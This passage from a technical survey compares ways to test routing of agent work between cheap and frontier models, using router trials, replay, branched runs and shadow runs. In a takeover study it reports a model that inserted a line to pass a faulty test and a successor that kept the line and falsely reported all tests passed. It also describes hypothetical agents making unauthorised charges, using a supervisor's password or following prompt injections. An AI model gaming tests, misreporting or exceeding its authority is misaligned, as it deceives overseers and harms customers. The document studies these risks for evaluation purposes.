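Son and colleagues trained the router on 400 of these bugs and many artificial ones, then tested it on the remaining 100. They calculated its results from complete runs of each model. This is sound because Gemini always starts the task from scratch, so an escalated run is a few turns by the cheap model followed by an ordinary Gemini run. The same method would not work for Switchyard, where Opus takes over a half-finished task and the resulting run doesn't match any recorded one.

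The router's score is the area under a curve of bugs fixed against cost, plotted across every threshold and scaled so that the cheap model alone sits at zero on both axes and Gemini alone at one. With DeepSeek as the cheap model, a router that read two turns scored 0.780, against 0.627 for one that saw only the bug report. With GPT-5 mini, a router that read four turns scored 0.709, against 0.565 for the best router that saw only the report. The paper gives a proportional mix of the two models a score of 0, but such a mix traces a straight line, and the area under that line is 0.5 on this scale. The routers' scores should therefore be compared with 0.5.

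The improvement amounts to few extra bugs fixed. DeepSeek and Gemini differ by only about 8 bugs fixed per 100, so a gain of 0.15 on this scale means roughly one more bug fixed in the test set at a given cost, or about two for GPT-5 mini. Reading the early turns also did not make the estimates better at separating the cheap model's successes from its failures. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the DeepSeek version scored 0.620 without the early turns and 0.605 after two. On artificial bugs from unfamiliar code, the GPT-5 mini version routed worse after reading the early turns than before. Son and colleagues suspect that a difference between the sets of bugs explains this, but waiting a few turns still needs a larger test.

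The break-even value is also much higher here than in the Switchyard trial. Gemini cost about 74 cents more per bug than DeepSeek and fixed 8 percentage points more of the bugs, so it justifies its extra cost only if a fix is worth more than about $9, as it often will be for a professional software team.

Son and colleagues scored only whether the final code passed the tests, so the trial did not measure safety-relevant behaviour. They warn that people could misuse such routing to avoid frontier models with strong safeguards, and they leave routing for safety to future work. Starting again is safer with code than with most other work, because a coding agent can discard the cheap model's edits, whereas a shop can't easily take back a refund.

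### Routing individual tool calls

In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, choose a model for each request that requires a tool. Their router, a small language model with 66 million parameters, adds less than 20 milliseconds of delay. It reads the user's latest message, a shortened list of the available tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits. It then estimates the chance that each of eight models will make a correct tool call. The router picks the model that cost least on similar data among those with at least a 50% chance, or the model most likely to succeed if none reaches 50%.

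Agarwal and colleagues use measured costs rather than list prices because some cheap models write so much that they lose part of their price advantage. Kimi K2.5, for example, cost 31% more per request than a response of average length would have cost at its list prices.

They trained and tested the router on 122,267 examples from five public benchmarks, keeping 12,282 for the final test.

| Model or router | Correct | Cost per 1,000 requests |
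|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | $6.42 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 82.3% | $4.31 |
| Switchcraft | 82.9% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5-nano | 79.2% | $0.19 |

Switchcraft cost 84% less than GPT-5.3-chat, the most accurate single model. Its 82.9% accuracy comes from the best of 20 training runs, which averaged 81.9%, so the evidence supports equal but not higher accuracy. GPT-5-nano was even cheaper, but Switchcraft is worth the extra cost if a correct call is worth more than about 1.3 cents, a much easier condition to meet than the ones above.

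The saving holds for requests like those in the training data. The router's error rate rose with the number of tools available, from 15.3% for one tool to 39.8% for 11 to 50. A router of the same design trained on ordinary chat was about 5 points less accurate, so a company can't assume that a router tuned for its chatbot will suit its agent.

Switchcraft was also not fully a live trial, because nobody executed the tool calls. The benchmarks involve thousands of tools, many of them private, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each call with a reference answer. The standard BFCL checker accepted 35.1% of GPT-5.3-chat's answers, while their own checker accepted 85.8%, mainly because it allowed harmless differences such as the order of items in a list.

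They also split conversations into separate turns and scored each one, so a model's earlier mistakes never affected its later turns. If each turn in a five-turn case had an independent 83% chance of being right, all five would be right only 39% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues explain well why tool errors matter, with examples including an agent that should buy 150 shares but sells them instead, or buys 1,500. Yet they score such an order as one wrong answer, the same as a call with a missing bracket. They do not separately score harmful calls or calls the user never authorised.

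### Twelve coding tasks

Khalil, in *Subtask-Specific Routing*, reports a trial by LiteLLM, a company that makes routing software. The router infers from the agent's recent tool calls whether the agent is exploring, changing or testing code. It uses DeepSeek V4 Flash for exploring, Claude Haiku 4.5 for running tests, and Claude Opus 5 for writing changes. To avoid constant switching, it switches only after two consecutive calls of a new kind.

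Khalil reports that a router matched the quality of Opus alone for 46% less money, but the comparison covers only the nine SWE-bench Verified tasks that both set-ups solved, so their quality was bound to be equal. Opus alone cost $2.82 on those tasks and the router cost $1.51. The router's costs for all 12 tasks in the full run add up to $3.12, so the three tasks left out cost it $1.61, more than the other nine together. Khalil doesn't give the cost of Opus alone on those three tasks or say which set-up, if either, solved them. A fair comparison has to include every task, because failed attempts also cost money, and a cheap model that struggles for many turns before failing can be expensive.

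Even with full results, 12 tasks would be too few. Each task is worth 8.3 points, which is the entire gap between Opus and Nemotron in the Switchyard trial. Costs are also uncertain. Bai and colleagues found that the cost of one model's attempts at the same bug can vary twofold. Khalil calls the work an experiment and says that firm conclusions need more traffic. In an earlier LiteLLM test of a router that judges how difficult a request is, quality fell on a related set of coding tasks, and savings were smallest for work on whole code repositories.

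Khalil's figures support the idea that exploring is cheap, since it took 73% of the turns and cost 14 cents in total. However, the trial did not score safety-relevant behaviour. Under this division of labour, the cheap model reads most of the files, so it is usually the first to encounter any prompt injection, and Mane's probe suggests that it may well follow the injected instructions.

### Prompts adapted to each model

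A model's success rate depends partly on its instructions, though the trials so far mostly treat it as fixed. Two models can fail in different ways on the same prompt, so a prompt written for the frontier model may make the cheap one look worse than it is. In December 2026, Nambiar published *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, an experiment that adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar reports results for three budgets on tasks that were not used for tuning.

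The saving in the title comes from better prompts and, in one configuration, routing. To learn what routing adds, a company should compare a routed agent with a cheap model that already has its own adapted prompt. Otherwise it may build a router to fix a problem that a few sentences of instruction would have solved.

Nambiar's costs exclude developer time, which can be substantial. Opus and Nemotron differed in cost by 7.4 cents per task, so a company would need to run about 13,500 tasks to recover $1,000 of developer time spent on prompts. Developers also have to repeat this work when a model changes.

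The method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. The results cover task success and cost but don't separately measure safety-relevant behaviour. In banking, this matters for tuning the prompt as well as for scoring the agent. If the success check ignores how the agent reached its result, a developer who tunes the prompt for more successes may encourage transfers made without the required approval.

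## Replayed runs and branched runs of agents

Replay avoids the cost of new trials by using logs of finished cases, which most companies already have. One way is to give the cheap model each situation from the frontier model's runs and check which action it would choose. Another is to look up how the cheap model did when it handled the same task alone, and assume it would do equally well after taking over partway.

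Both versions go wrong for agents because each action changes what the agent sees next. Suppose the cheap model, asked to refund the torn jacket, would look up the customer's latest order, which is for a pair of boots. The frontier model looked up the right order, so the log continues with the payment record for the jacket. In a replay, the cheap model receives that record and approves the right refund. The replay counts one mismatched step, but in real use the cheap model would have refunded the price of the boots.

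Replay can also underrate a better model. Pan's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* describes a team whose new model won only 47% of comparisons with the old one, although the vendor's tests had ranked it clearly higher. The users in the log were answering the old model, so when the new model asked a sharper question, the logged reply no longer fitted, and an AI judge counted the mismatch against the new model. This is one anecdote from a blog, but the same thing can happen in any logged conversation.

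### How quickly a log stops applying

Suppose the cheap model picks the logged action with probability $q$ at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that an $n$-step log stays valid to the end is $q^n$. With $q = 0.9$,

$$0.9^{6} \approx 0.53 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{50} \approx 0.005 .$$

A six-step refund log would therefore stay valid in about 53% of runs, and a 50-step coding log in about 0.5%. On average, the cheap model would diverge from the 50-step log after about nine actions. It would have to match the frontier model 98.6% of the time for half of the 50-step logs to stay valid.

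When the second model takes a different action from the one in the log, the result may not change. Two different searches can find the same file, and an agent can recover from a mistake. To learn how often a different action leads to a different result, researchers have to let the second model continue the task from that point.

### The replay gap

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, did this with branched runs on real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. One of two small open models, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-14B, first worked on a bug until it finished or had used 50 steps. For each of two points, 30% and 70% of the way through that run, a program then built a fresh copy of the environment, re-ran the commands recorded up to that point and gave the other model the same history to continue from. The copies were accurate, with 99.99% of the 11,702 re-run commands returning the same success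 or error code as before.

Each branching point also had a control branch, in which the original model continued from the same place. A model rarely repeats a run exactly, so the control branches show how much would have changed without a switch. The study used 30 bugs in each of six set-ups, for about 900 runs in total.

After an early switch, the first action differed from the log in 74% of branches when the larger model took over and 77% when the smaller one did. In the control branches, the figures were 35% and 6%. The table shows how much of the remaining log still applied, counting the actions before the first difference.

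| Switch | Log still valid after the switch | Log still valid in control branches |
|---|---|---|
| Small to large, at 30% of the run | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large, at 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small, at 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small, at 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch, a replay would therefore judge 92% to 97% of the later steps in situations that never arose. This measure is strict because it compares commands character by character, so two models that read the same file with differently worded commands count as diverging. The control branches don't fully correct for this, since a model tends to keep its own phrasing. But the finished work also differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the code that a lookup predicted had a similarity of at most 0.11 to the code the switched run produced. When a model's own earlier code was used to predict the code from its control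 branch, the similarity was 0.31 to 0.53.

Gonuguntla also checked whether the second model's own run on the same bug would predict the result of a switch. The prediction was right for 97% to 100% of branches, but only because nearly every run failed. It was wrong in all five branches where either the predicted or the real result was a success. It missed three successes and wrongly predicted two others, so always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

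In a separate count, switching models changed whether the bug got fixed in five branches, while the result changed in none of the 359 control branches. But those five branches involve only three bugs. If such changes were equally likely with and without a switch, the changes for all three bugs would appear only in switched branches one time in eight.

The study shows convincingly that logs soon stop matching, but because the original runs fixed only 0% to 3% of the bugs, it gives little evidence of how far replay would mislead a company whose agents usually succeed. The two models also ran in different compressed formats, so the study compares two deployments, not just two model sizes.

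### Randomness at temperature zero

The control branches show another weakness of replay. Even when the smaller model continued its own run after an early branch, only 27% of its log still applied. It departed from its log in more than 90% of control branches, and the larger model did so in about half. Gonuguntla ran everything at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token and should in theory repeat itself exactly.

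*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this nondeterminism mainly to the changing load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how it rounds numbers. Occasionally the rounding changes which token comes out as most likely.

A single changed token can change the outcome of a long run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that two runs of the same agent typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django. One run then continued "Let me search", searched a single file, and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program.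 The other continued "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and fixed the bug.

Across ten runs of the full benchmark, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread. Temperature zero also lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a company that uses it for repeatability may be testing a worse agent than the one it will deploy. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Because results vary between runs, measuring what a switch does to a particular task also takes several switched branches and several controls from the same point.

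### What a model inherits at a handoff

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models in much larger trials, and had the successes that Gonuguntla's study lacked. It covered 58,000 attempts at the 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The models switched during live runs, at seven different points, and the second model received the edited files and the full history.

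We can calculate how wrong a lookup would have been from Ganz and colleagues' results, although they didn't test replay. A lookup would have predicted the success rate in the middle column, which is the second model's rate when it worked alone on the same bugs.

| Handoff | Second model alone | Actual result after the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Luna to Sol | 83.7% | 67.5% |
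| Opus to Haiku | 54.6% | 65.6% |
| Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 81.0% |

A lookup would have overestimated escalation by 10 to 16 points and underestimated handing work down to the cheap model by 11 to 17. For the GPT pair, it would have put escalation 20 points ahead, when handing down actually did 13.5 points better. The two directions cover slightly different sets of bugs, but each model's score when working alone differs by at most 5 points between the sets, which is too little to explain the reversal.

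The likely reason is that the weak model's mistakes mislead the strong model, while the strong model's earlier work helps the weak one. When Ganz and colleagues deleted the history and kept only the edited files, success after escalation rose from 67.5% to 79.7% for the GPT pair and from 69.2% to 72.4% for the Claude pair. Deleting the history before handing work from the strong model to the weak one lowered success by about 5 points in both pairs. Escalating from Haiku to Opus with the full history cost $1.61 per bug, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone and $0.90 for abandoning Haiku's attempt and starting again with Opus.

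The pattern depends on when the important information arrives. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements gradually, escalation between the Claude models recovered 86% of the quality gap, while handing down recovered only 31%. A refund case where the customer mentions a gift card on the fourth turn is probably more like these conversations than like a bug report.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, used branched runs to look for the best moment to hand a task to a cheaper model. They restored the files from recorded runs at six points and let the small Qwen3.8-27B continue. When it took over from Kimi K3 45% of the way through, it solved 72.6% of 113 long coding tasks. Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5%, or one more task. The reported cost fell by 61.5%, but this counts Qwen as free because a company can run it on its own machines. The 45% point was also identified as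 a good one only after the results were in. The researchers then studied tasks in which Qwen failed from one handoff point and succeeded from the next, to find out what makes a handoff succeed. Some of those successes may be luck, which repeated branches from the same point would reveal.

The form of the inherited history also matters. *Handoff Debt* (2026) reports 6,120 runs in which one coding agent took over another's interrupted task. In all nine pairings of models, the successor needed fewer steps when it received the full record rather than just the files. Short notes gave most of this benefit.

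A handoff has measurable effects even when the second model writes a single reply and uses no tools. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every ordered pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. Model $A$ wrote every reply except the last, which model $B$ wrote. The researchers compared the resulting score with $B$'s score when it wrote every reply itself.

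On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching models partway through a conversation changed scores by about −8 to +13 percentage points. GPT-5-nano met all the instructions in 33.3% of conversations on its own and in 46.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 42.9% to 35.4% when GPT-5-nano had written them. The effect was statistically significant in 18 of 72 pairings, where chance alone would produce about four. Some of the effect arises because the score also depends on how well the first model followed the earlier instructions. But scores also shifted by up to about 4 points on questions about a passage of text, even though the second model could still read the passage.

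Khraishi and colleagues then fitted a simple model to the changes,

$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \varepsilon_{A,B},$$

where $\mu$ is the average change, $\alpha_A$ is the influence of the model that wrote the earlier part (the prefix), $\beta_B$ is the sensitivity of the model that continues (the suffix), and $\varepsilon_{A,B}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. Prefix and suffix effects together predicted 70% to 74% of the variation in pairings left out of the fit. A company could therefore screen many pairs of models without testing each one. It would have to do so for each kind of work, because a model's sensitivity on one benchmark was a poor guide to its sensitivity on the other.

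### Labels for single steps

A task with $m$ steps can be divided among $n$ models in $n^m$ ways, or about a quadrillion for two models and 50 steps, so testing them all is impossible. In *TwinRouterBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead started from a successful run by a strong model. They gave one step at a time to a cheaper tier, ran the task to the end, and kept the change if the task still succeeded without extra steps. This produced 970 situations, each labelled with the cheapest tier that appeared good enough.

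The labels come from live runs, but scoring a router against them is also a form of replay. The static test counts a whole task as failed if the router sends any step to a tier below its label. One router based on hand-written rules failed this test on 39 of 40 software bugs. When Yang and colleagues ran it live on 100 other bugs, it fixed 73, and Claude Opus 4.6 alone fixed 74. The comparison is rough because the two sets of bugs are not random samples, but the static test makes no allowance for agents that recover from a weak step.

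The static test did correctly rate the router as uneconomical on software bugs. In the live test, the router cost $173, compared with $55 for Opus. The labels were also good training data. A simple router trained on them fixed 75 of the 100 bugs for $26.

### Reweighting logged runs

Off-policy evaluation is a more careful statistical method for learning from another decision-maker's records. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions, such as a model. The method gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce and less to the others.

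Suppose the frontier model asks for a photo in 80% of damage claims and refunds at once in the other 20%, while the cheap model would do each half the time. Cases with a photo end well 90% of the time, and cases without one 60% of the time. The frontier model's average is 84%. To estimate the cheap model's, the shop multiplies each photo case by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each immediate refund by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$:

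$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75 .$$

This is the right answer, and the cheap model never had to handle a case. For a run of several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step,

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a_t$ after history $h_t$.

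The method fails on long runs because a few very large weights dominate the average. If every step involved the same choice as the photo example, the average squared weight would grow by a factor of $0.5^2/0.8 + 0.5^2/0.2 \approx 1.56$ per step. By the usual rule of thumb, matching the precision of 100 direct runs would then take about 1,500 logged runs of six steps, or 490 billion logged runs of 50 steps. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the amount of data needed can double with every added step.

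*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) names the problem and proposes avoiding it by comparing how often the two policies reach each situation. This works best when situations recur, but an agent's context is a long text that rarely appears twice. Another refinement weights each reward only by the choices made before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the error in runs of limited length. This weighting doesn't help when the only score comes at the end, as it does for most agent tasks.

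The problem is worse with free text, because even one message is a long series of choices. If one model gives each token of a 200-token message a probability 5% higher than the other does, the ratio for that message alone is about 17,000. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) add in *OTROPE* that companies often can't get these probabilities from a provider. Their alternative weights answers by similarity of meaning and corrects an AI judge with a small number of human ratings, but it applies to single responses.

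Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in multi-step agents in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and simple reweighting sometimes ranked the agents almost exactly backwards. The team instead trained a model of the environment on the logs and let the new agent act inside it. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the real ones. However, most of these tests ranked five versions of one agent that differed only in how often they acted at random, which is much easier than comparing a cheap model with a frontier model from another family. The method also feeds signals directly into the agent's internals, so it isn't suited to a model that a company can reach only through a provider.

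### Where replay still works

Replay is sound when the choice under test doesn't affect the next input. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, developed it to test rules for choosing news stories on Yahoo's front page. They kept only the logged visits in which the new rule would have chosen the story that was actually shown, and the results agreed well with live tests. The guarantee in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) requires that the visits be independent of one another and that the original system picked stories at random with equal probability.

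A company can meet those conditions if its router decides once per task. It could assign refund cases to the cheap or the frontier model by coin toss for a week, then evaluate any router on the cases, about half, where it would have chosen the same model. The company wouldn't need the models' text probabilities, because only the choice of model has to match. If it tossed a coin at every step, only about one in 64 six-step cases would match the router's choices throughout. The experiment also requires the cheap model to handle real customers.

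Stored trial results work for the same reason. Kumar and Saminathan looked up three saved outcomes for each task and model. Their routers never changed models within a task, so every outcome came from a run that could really have happened.

Replay can also be used for the narrower question of what a model would do next in a recorded situation. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) takes this approach with a coaching assistant, evaluating the choice of tool and conversational style one turn at a time. The paper makes no claim about the long-term effect.

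### Harm that never enters the frontier model's log

Suppose the cheap model refunds the boots by mistake, notices the error and charges the customer's card without authorisation to recover the money. The frontier model never refunded the boots, so its log contains no situation in which that charge would make sense. A replay could test the cheap model on every logged step without revealing the charge. In general, a harmful action that follows from the cheap model's own earlier choices will be missing from the frontier model's log. This is an inference from how replay works, because none of the replay and switching studies above scored harmful actions.

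Reweighting can't correct for events missing from the logs. If no logged run contains an unauthorised charge, every term in the weighted average is zero, so the estimated rate of such charges is also zero, however often the cheap model would make them.

Checking the next action is still worthwhile for some risks. If the frontier model once read a file containing a prompt injection, the company can show the cheap model the same file and see whether it follows the injected instructions. Failing this test is evidence of a weakness, but passing it is less reassuring because the frontier model wrote the preceding steps, and Khraishi and colleagues found that a good prefix can improve a weaker model's behaviour.

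Escalation carries a related risk, because a frontier model may do worse when it takes over a weaker model's session than when it starts the task itself. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by having frontier models take over sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated on a test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to repair the work, tell the team and make no false claims. Frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the start. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the finished code still contained the cheat.

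In one case, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the code would pass a faulty test. When Claude Opus 5.5 took over, it called the test a typo but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the faulty test failing. Showing the new model exactly what had changed reduced the number of runs in which an improperly edited test survived from 17 of 18 to 1, but code written to cheat a test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. Testing the frontier model only on whole tasks would miss these failures, so a company that relies on escalation has to test takeovers as well.

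Branched runs can test both risks if someone scores the agent's conduct as well as its result. The company can start the cheap model early in a logged case, let it make its own mistakes, and then hand the case to the frontier model. A coding agent's environment is easy to copy because it is mostly files. A shop would need a test version of its payment system, because re-running the logged commands on the real one could pay the same refund twice. It would also need a simulated customer, because the real customer replied only to the messages in the log.

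## Shadow runs on production traffic

A shadow run tests the cheap model on current customer requests, which may involve a new product or a returns policy that changed last week. A bad answer from the cheap model harms nobody as long as its tools can't affect anything real. That condition is hard to meet for agents, and every way of meeting it hides some of what the cheap model would have done.

### The steps of a shadow run

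Suppose the shop handles all refunds with a frontier model and wants to test a cheap one. A program first picks a random sample of cases, perhaps 10%. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic*, the documentation for a shadow-testing tool, describes sampling requests from one team, user or access key. By default, the tool runs a test for seven days or until the test's budget runs out.

The program then copies the context, including the policy, the conversation, the tool descriptions and the records as they stood at that moment. Anything missing from the copy would put the cheap model at an unfair disadvantage. The cheap model works from the copy, and the program stores its output without sending it. This run can happen after the live reply has gone out, so the customer waits no longer than usual. *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends logging the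 input, both outputs, the time and cost of each, and enough detail about the request to break the results down later. For agents, the log also needs every tool call, because two similar messages can accompany different refunds.

Finally, a person, a program or another model grades both results. LiteLLM's tool uses a model judge that sees the two answers under randomly assigned labels. The judge can also grade each answer from 1 to 5, since it may prefer one answer even when both are poor.

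Sampling single turns instead of whole cases distorts the comparison in two ways. First, the cheap model continues a conversation that the frontier model has handled so far, and Khraishi and colleagues found that good earlier replies can raise a weaker model's score. Second, the cheap model starts each conversation with an empty cache, so at Anthropic's prices for short prompts, its input looks ten times as expensive as it would with a full cache.

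Some disagreement between the models is due to chance. To measure how much, the shop can shadow the frontier model with a second copy of itself. If the two copies disagree on 8% of refunds, a 10% disagreement with the cheap model is little evidence that the cheap model behaves differently. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to a replay product, requires a similar control. The developer first re-runs a case unchanged, and tries another model only if the original result recurs.

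### Shadowing a router

A router can also be tested in shadow, often by logging only its decisions. tianpan.co's *Model Routing Is a System Design Problem, Not a Config Option* describes running a new router beside the old one, typically for five to seven days, without acting on its choices. The log shows how much work the new router would send to each tier, roughly what that would cost, and whether it sends nearly all work to one model.

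As in any replay, the log has no evidence of answer quality when the new router picks a model that didn't handle the case, so LiteLLM's tool runs the model the router picks and grades its answer. It can compare several router settings on the same sample.

Logging only the router's decisions is misleading if the router escalates. Switchyard's judge, for example, decides whether to escalate based on the cheap model's turns. If the shop's live agent is a frontier model, a shadow copy of that judge would get the frontier model's turns instead, which probably contain fewer mistakes. It would escalate too rarely, and the shop would underestimate its future bill. To test such a router, the shop has to run the cheap model from the start of each case.

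### Tools that change the world

A shadow agent with working tools would refund the jacket a second time. ZenML warns that under its product's default setting, a replayed refund call "refunds the card again". The program must therefore intercept every write, meaning any call that changes something, and give the shadow agent some other response. From the first write onward, the two agents are working under different conditions, because only the production agent's writes take effect.

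| What the program does with a write | What the shadow agent sees | What the comparison hides |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the run there | Nothing further | Everything the agent would have done next |
| Refuses the call | An error the live system never gave | The normal continuation; the error may also provoke a workaround |
| Returns the live run's recorded result | A real response, if the calls match | Any path the live agent did not take |
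| Returns a fixed success message | Success every time | Real rejections, such as a refund limit |
| Simulates the tool | A plausible response | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Diverts the write to a private copy of the database | Its own changes on top of real data | Effects outside the database, such as emails and card payments |

These choices determine whether the shadow agent ever has a reason to use the supervisor's password. A fixed success message removes the rejection that led to the misuse. Refusing every write creates far more rejections than the agent would normally meet, so it may exaggerate the risk. Recorded results are realistic until the agent makes a call that was not recorded, but Gonuguntla's branched runs show how soon one model's actions diverge from another's. ZenML's product can stop a replay when the agent makes an unrecorded call, which at least shows where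 the runs diverged.

Simulated tools keep the run going but are less realistic than real ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reports that, in a test based on 50 real interactions with Lark, an office application, a baseline simulator returned generic errors where the real server gave specific codes. Simulators written as code came much closer. The wording of an error matters for safety because an agent may respond to "request failed" by trying again and to "amount exceeds limit" by asking a supervisor. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judge accepted 96.7% of successful runs when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. It rejected 87.5% of failed runs in both cases. Long cases are probably harder to simulate, since *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites evidence that models predict a program's results less accurately as linked changes accumulate.

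A private copy of the database is the most faithful option for much office work. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (Roy and Hölzel, 2026) describes a version for PostgreSQL databases. The database stores the agent's changes in a separate table, and the agent reads the production data merged with those changes. If the agent marks an order as refunded, it sees that change, while everyone else sees the original record. Adding this to Plane, an open-source project-management application, took about 250 lines of code, plus about 540 for recording.

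Roy and Hölzel tested five models on 20 staged workflows, not on live traffic. The cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 47 rows it had not been asked to change in one workflow and 44 in another, mostly labels and assignments. A grader who looked only for the requested changes could miss these. Some models also failed to find the right tool because Plane calls a task a "work item", while the prompts called it an "issue". After a fix to the tool descriptions, GPT-4.1's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.79, while Flash-Lite's rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. A company should check its tools for such flaws before blaming the model.

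The copy covers only the database. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for rolling back an agent's sandbox, likewise notes that restoring the sandbox doesn't undo a change on a remote server unless that server cooperates. For refunds, the shop could use a private database with its payment provider's test system and end the run when the shadow agent needs a new reply from the customer.

Even read-only tools can cause problems. If the live agent works faster, the shadow agent may look up the jacket and find it already refunded. It will correctly decline to refund it again, but the grader will count that as a failure. The shop can prevent this by having the shadow agent read a copy of the records saved at the start of the case. Read-only tools can also leak data, for example if the agent obeys a prompt injection and puts the customer's address into a web search. A shadow agent therefore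 needs limits on where it can send requests, even when it can't write anything.

### A paired comparison

A shadow run produces two results for the same task, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the shop grades 1,000 refund tasks, with these invented results:

| | Cheap model passes | Cheap model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model passes | 800 | 60 |
| Frontier model fails | 50 | 90 |

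The frontier model passes 86.0% of the tasks and the cheap model 85.0%. Only the 110 tasks that one model passed and the other failed help show which is better, and these split 60 to 50 in the frontier model's favor. McNemar's test checks whether such a split is consistent with a fair coin, as *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains. A fair coin tossed 110 times would split at least this unevenly about 39% of the time, so the test detects no difference.

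That doesn't establish that the models are equally good. With 100 tasks and the same proportions, the test would also detect no difference, although the cheap model could be more than 7 points worse. The shop needs a range for the difference. If $b$ tasks were passed only by the frontier model, $c$ only by the cheap one, and $n$ is the total, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n} .$$

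Here the estimated difference between the models is 1.0 point, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.1. If each model had handled a separate group of 1,000 tasks, the interval would have been −2.1 to 4.1. Each group would have needed about 2,260 tasks to match the precision of the paired comparison.

The cheap model is non-inferior if the shop can rule out that it is worse than the frontier model by more than a chosen margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below it. The upper end here is 3.1 points, so the cheap model passes with a 5-point margin but fails with a 2-point one. Passing with a 2-point margin would take about 4,200 tasks if the proportions stayed the same.

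With a 3-point margin, the cheap model narrowly fails if the shop uses the 95% interval but passes if it uses a 90% interval, whose upper end is 2.7. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a 3-point margin and a 90% interval for compressed coding models. Either interval is defensible, but a company that chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the result it wants.

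The margin, meaning how much higher the cheap model's failure rate may be than the frontier model's, should be based on what a failure costs. In the Switchyard trial, the cheap model saved about 7.4 cents per task, or $7.40 per 100 tasks. If each failed refund costs the shop $3 in staff time, that saving covers about 2.5 extra failures per 100 tasks, so a 5-point margin would allow a model that loses money.

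The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. A sample of 1,000 turns from 200 conversations contains less information than 1,000 independent tasks, because one misunderstanding can spoil every later turn. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for such clustered data. With five turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between differences in the same conversation, the interval in the example would run from −2.0 to 4.0, wider than before.

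### Unauthorised actions in the same sample

Now suppose 12 of the cheap model's successes and 2 of the frontier model's involved an unauthorised action, such as using the supervisor's password. The quality score counts all 14 as passes, so the table stays the same.

The cheap model still passes if unauthorised actions count as failures. Even if all 14 were on different tasks that both models had passed, the gap would be 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, which is within the 5-point margin. But the cheap model took unauthorised actions on 12 tasks, compared with 2 for the frontier model. This difference is much clearer statistically than the difference in quality. If both models were equally likely to take unauthorised actions, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Over 100,000 refunds, the difference would mean about 1,000 more unauthorised actions.

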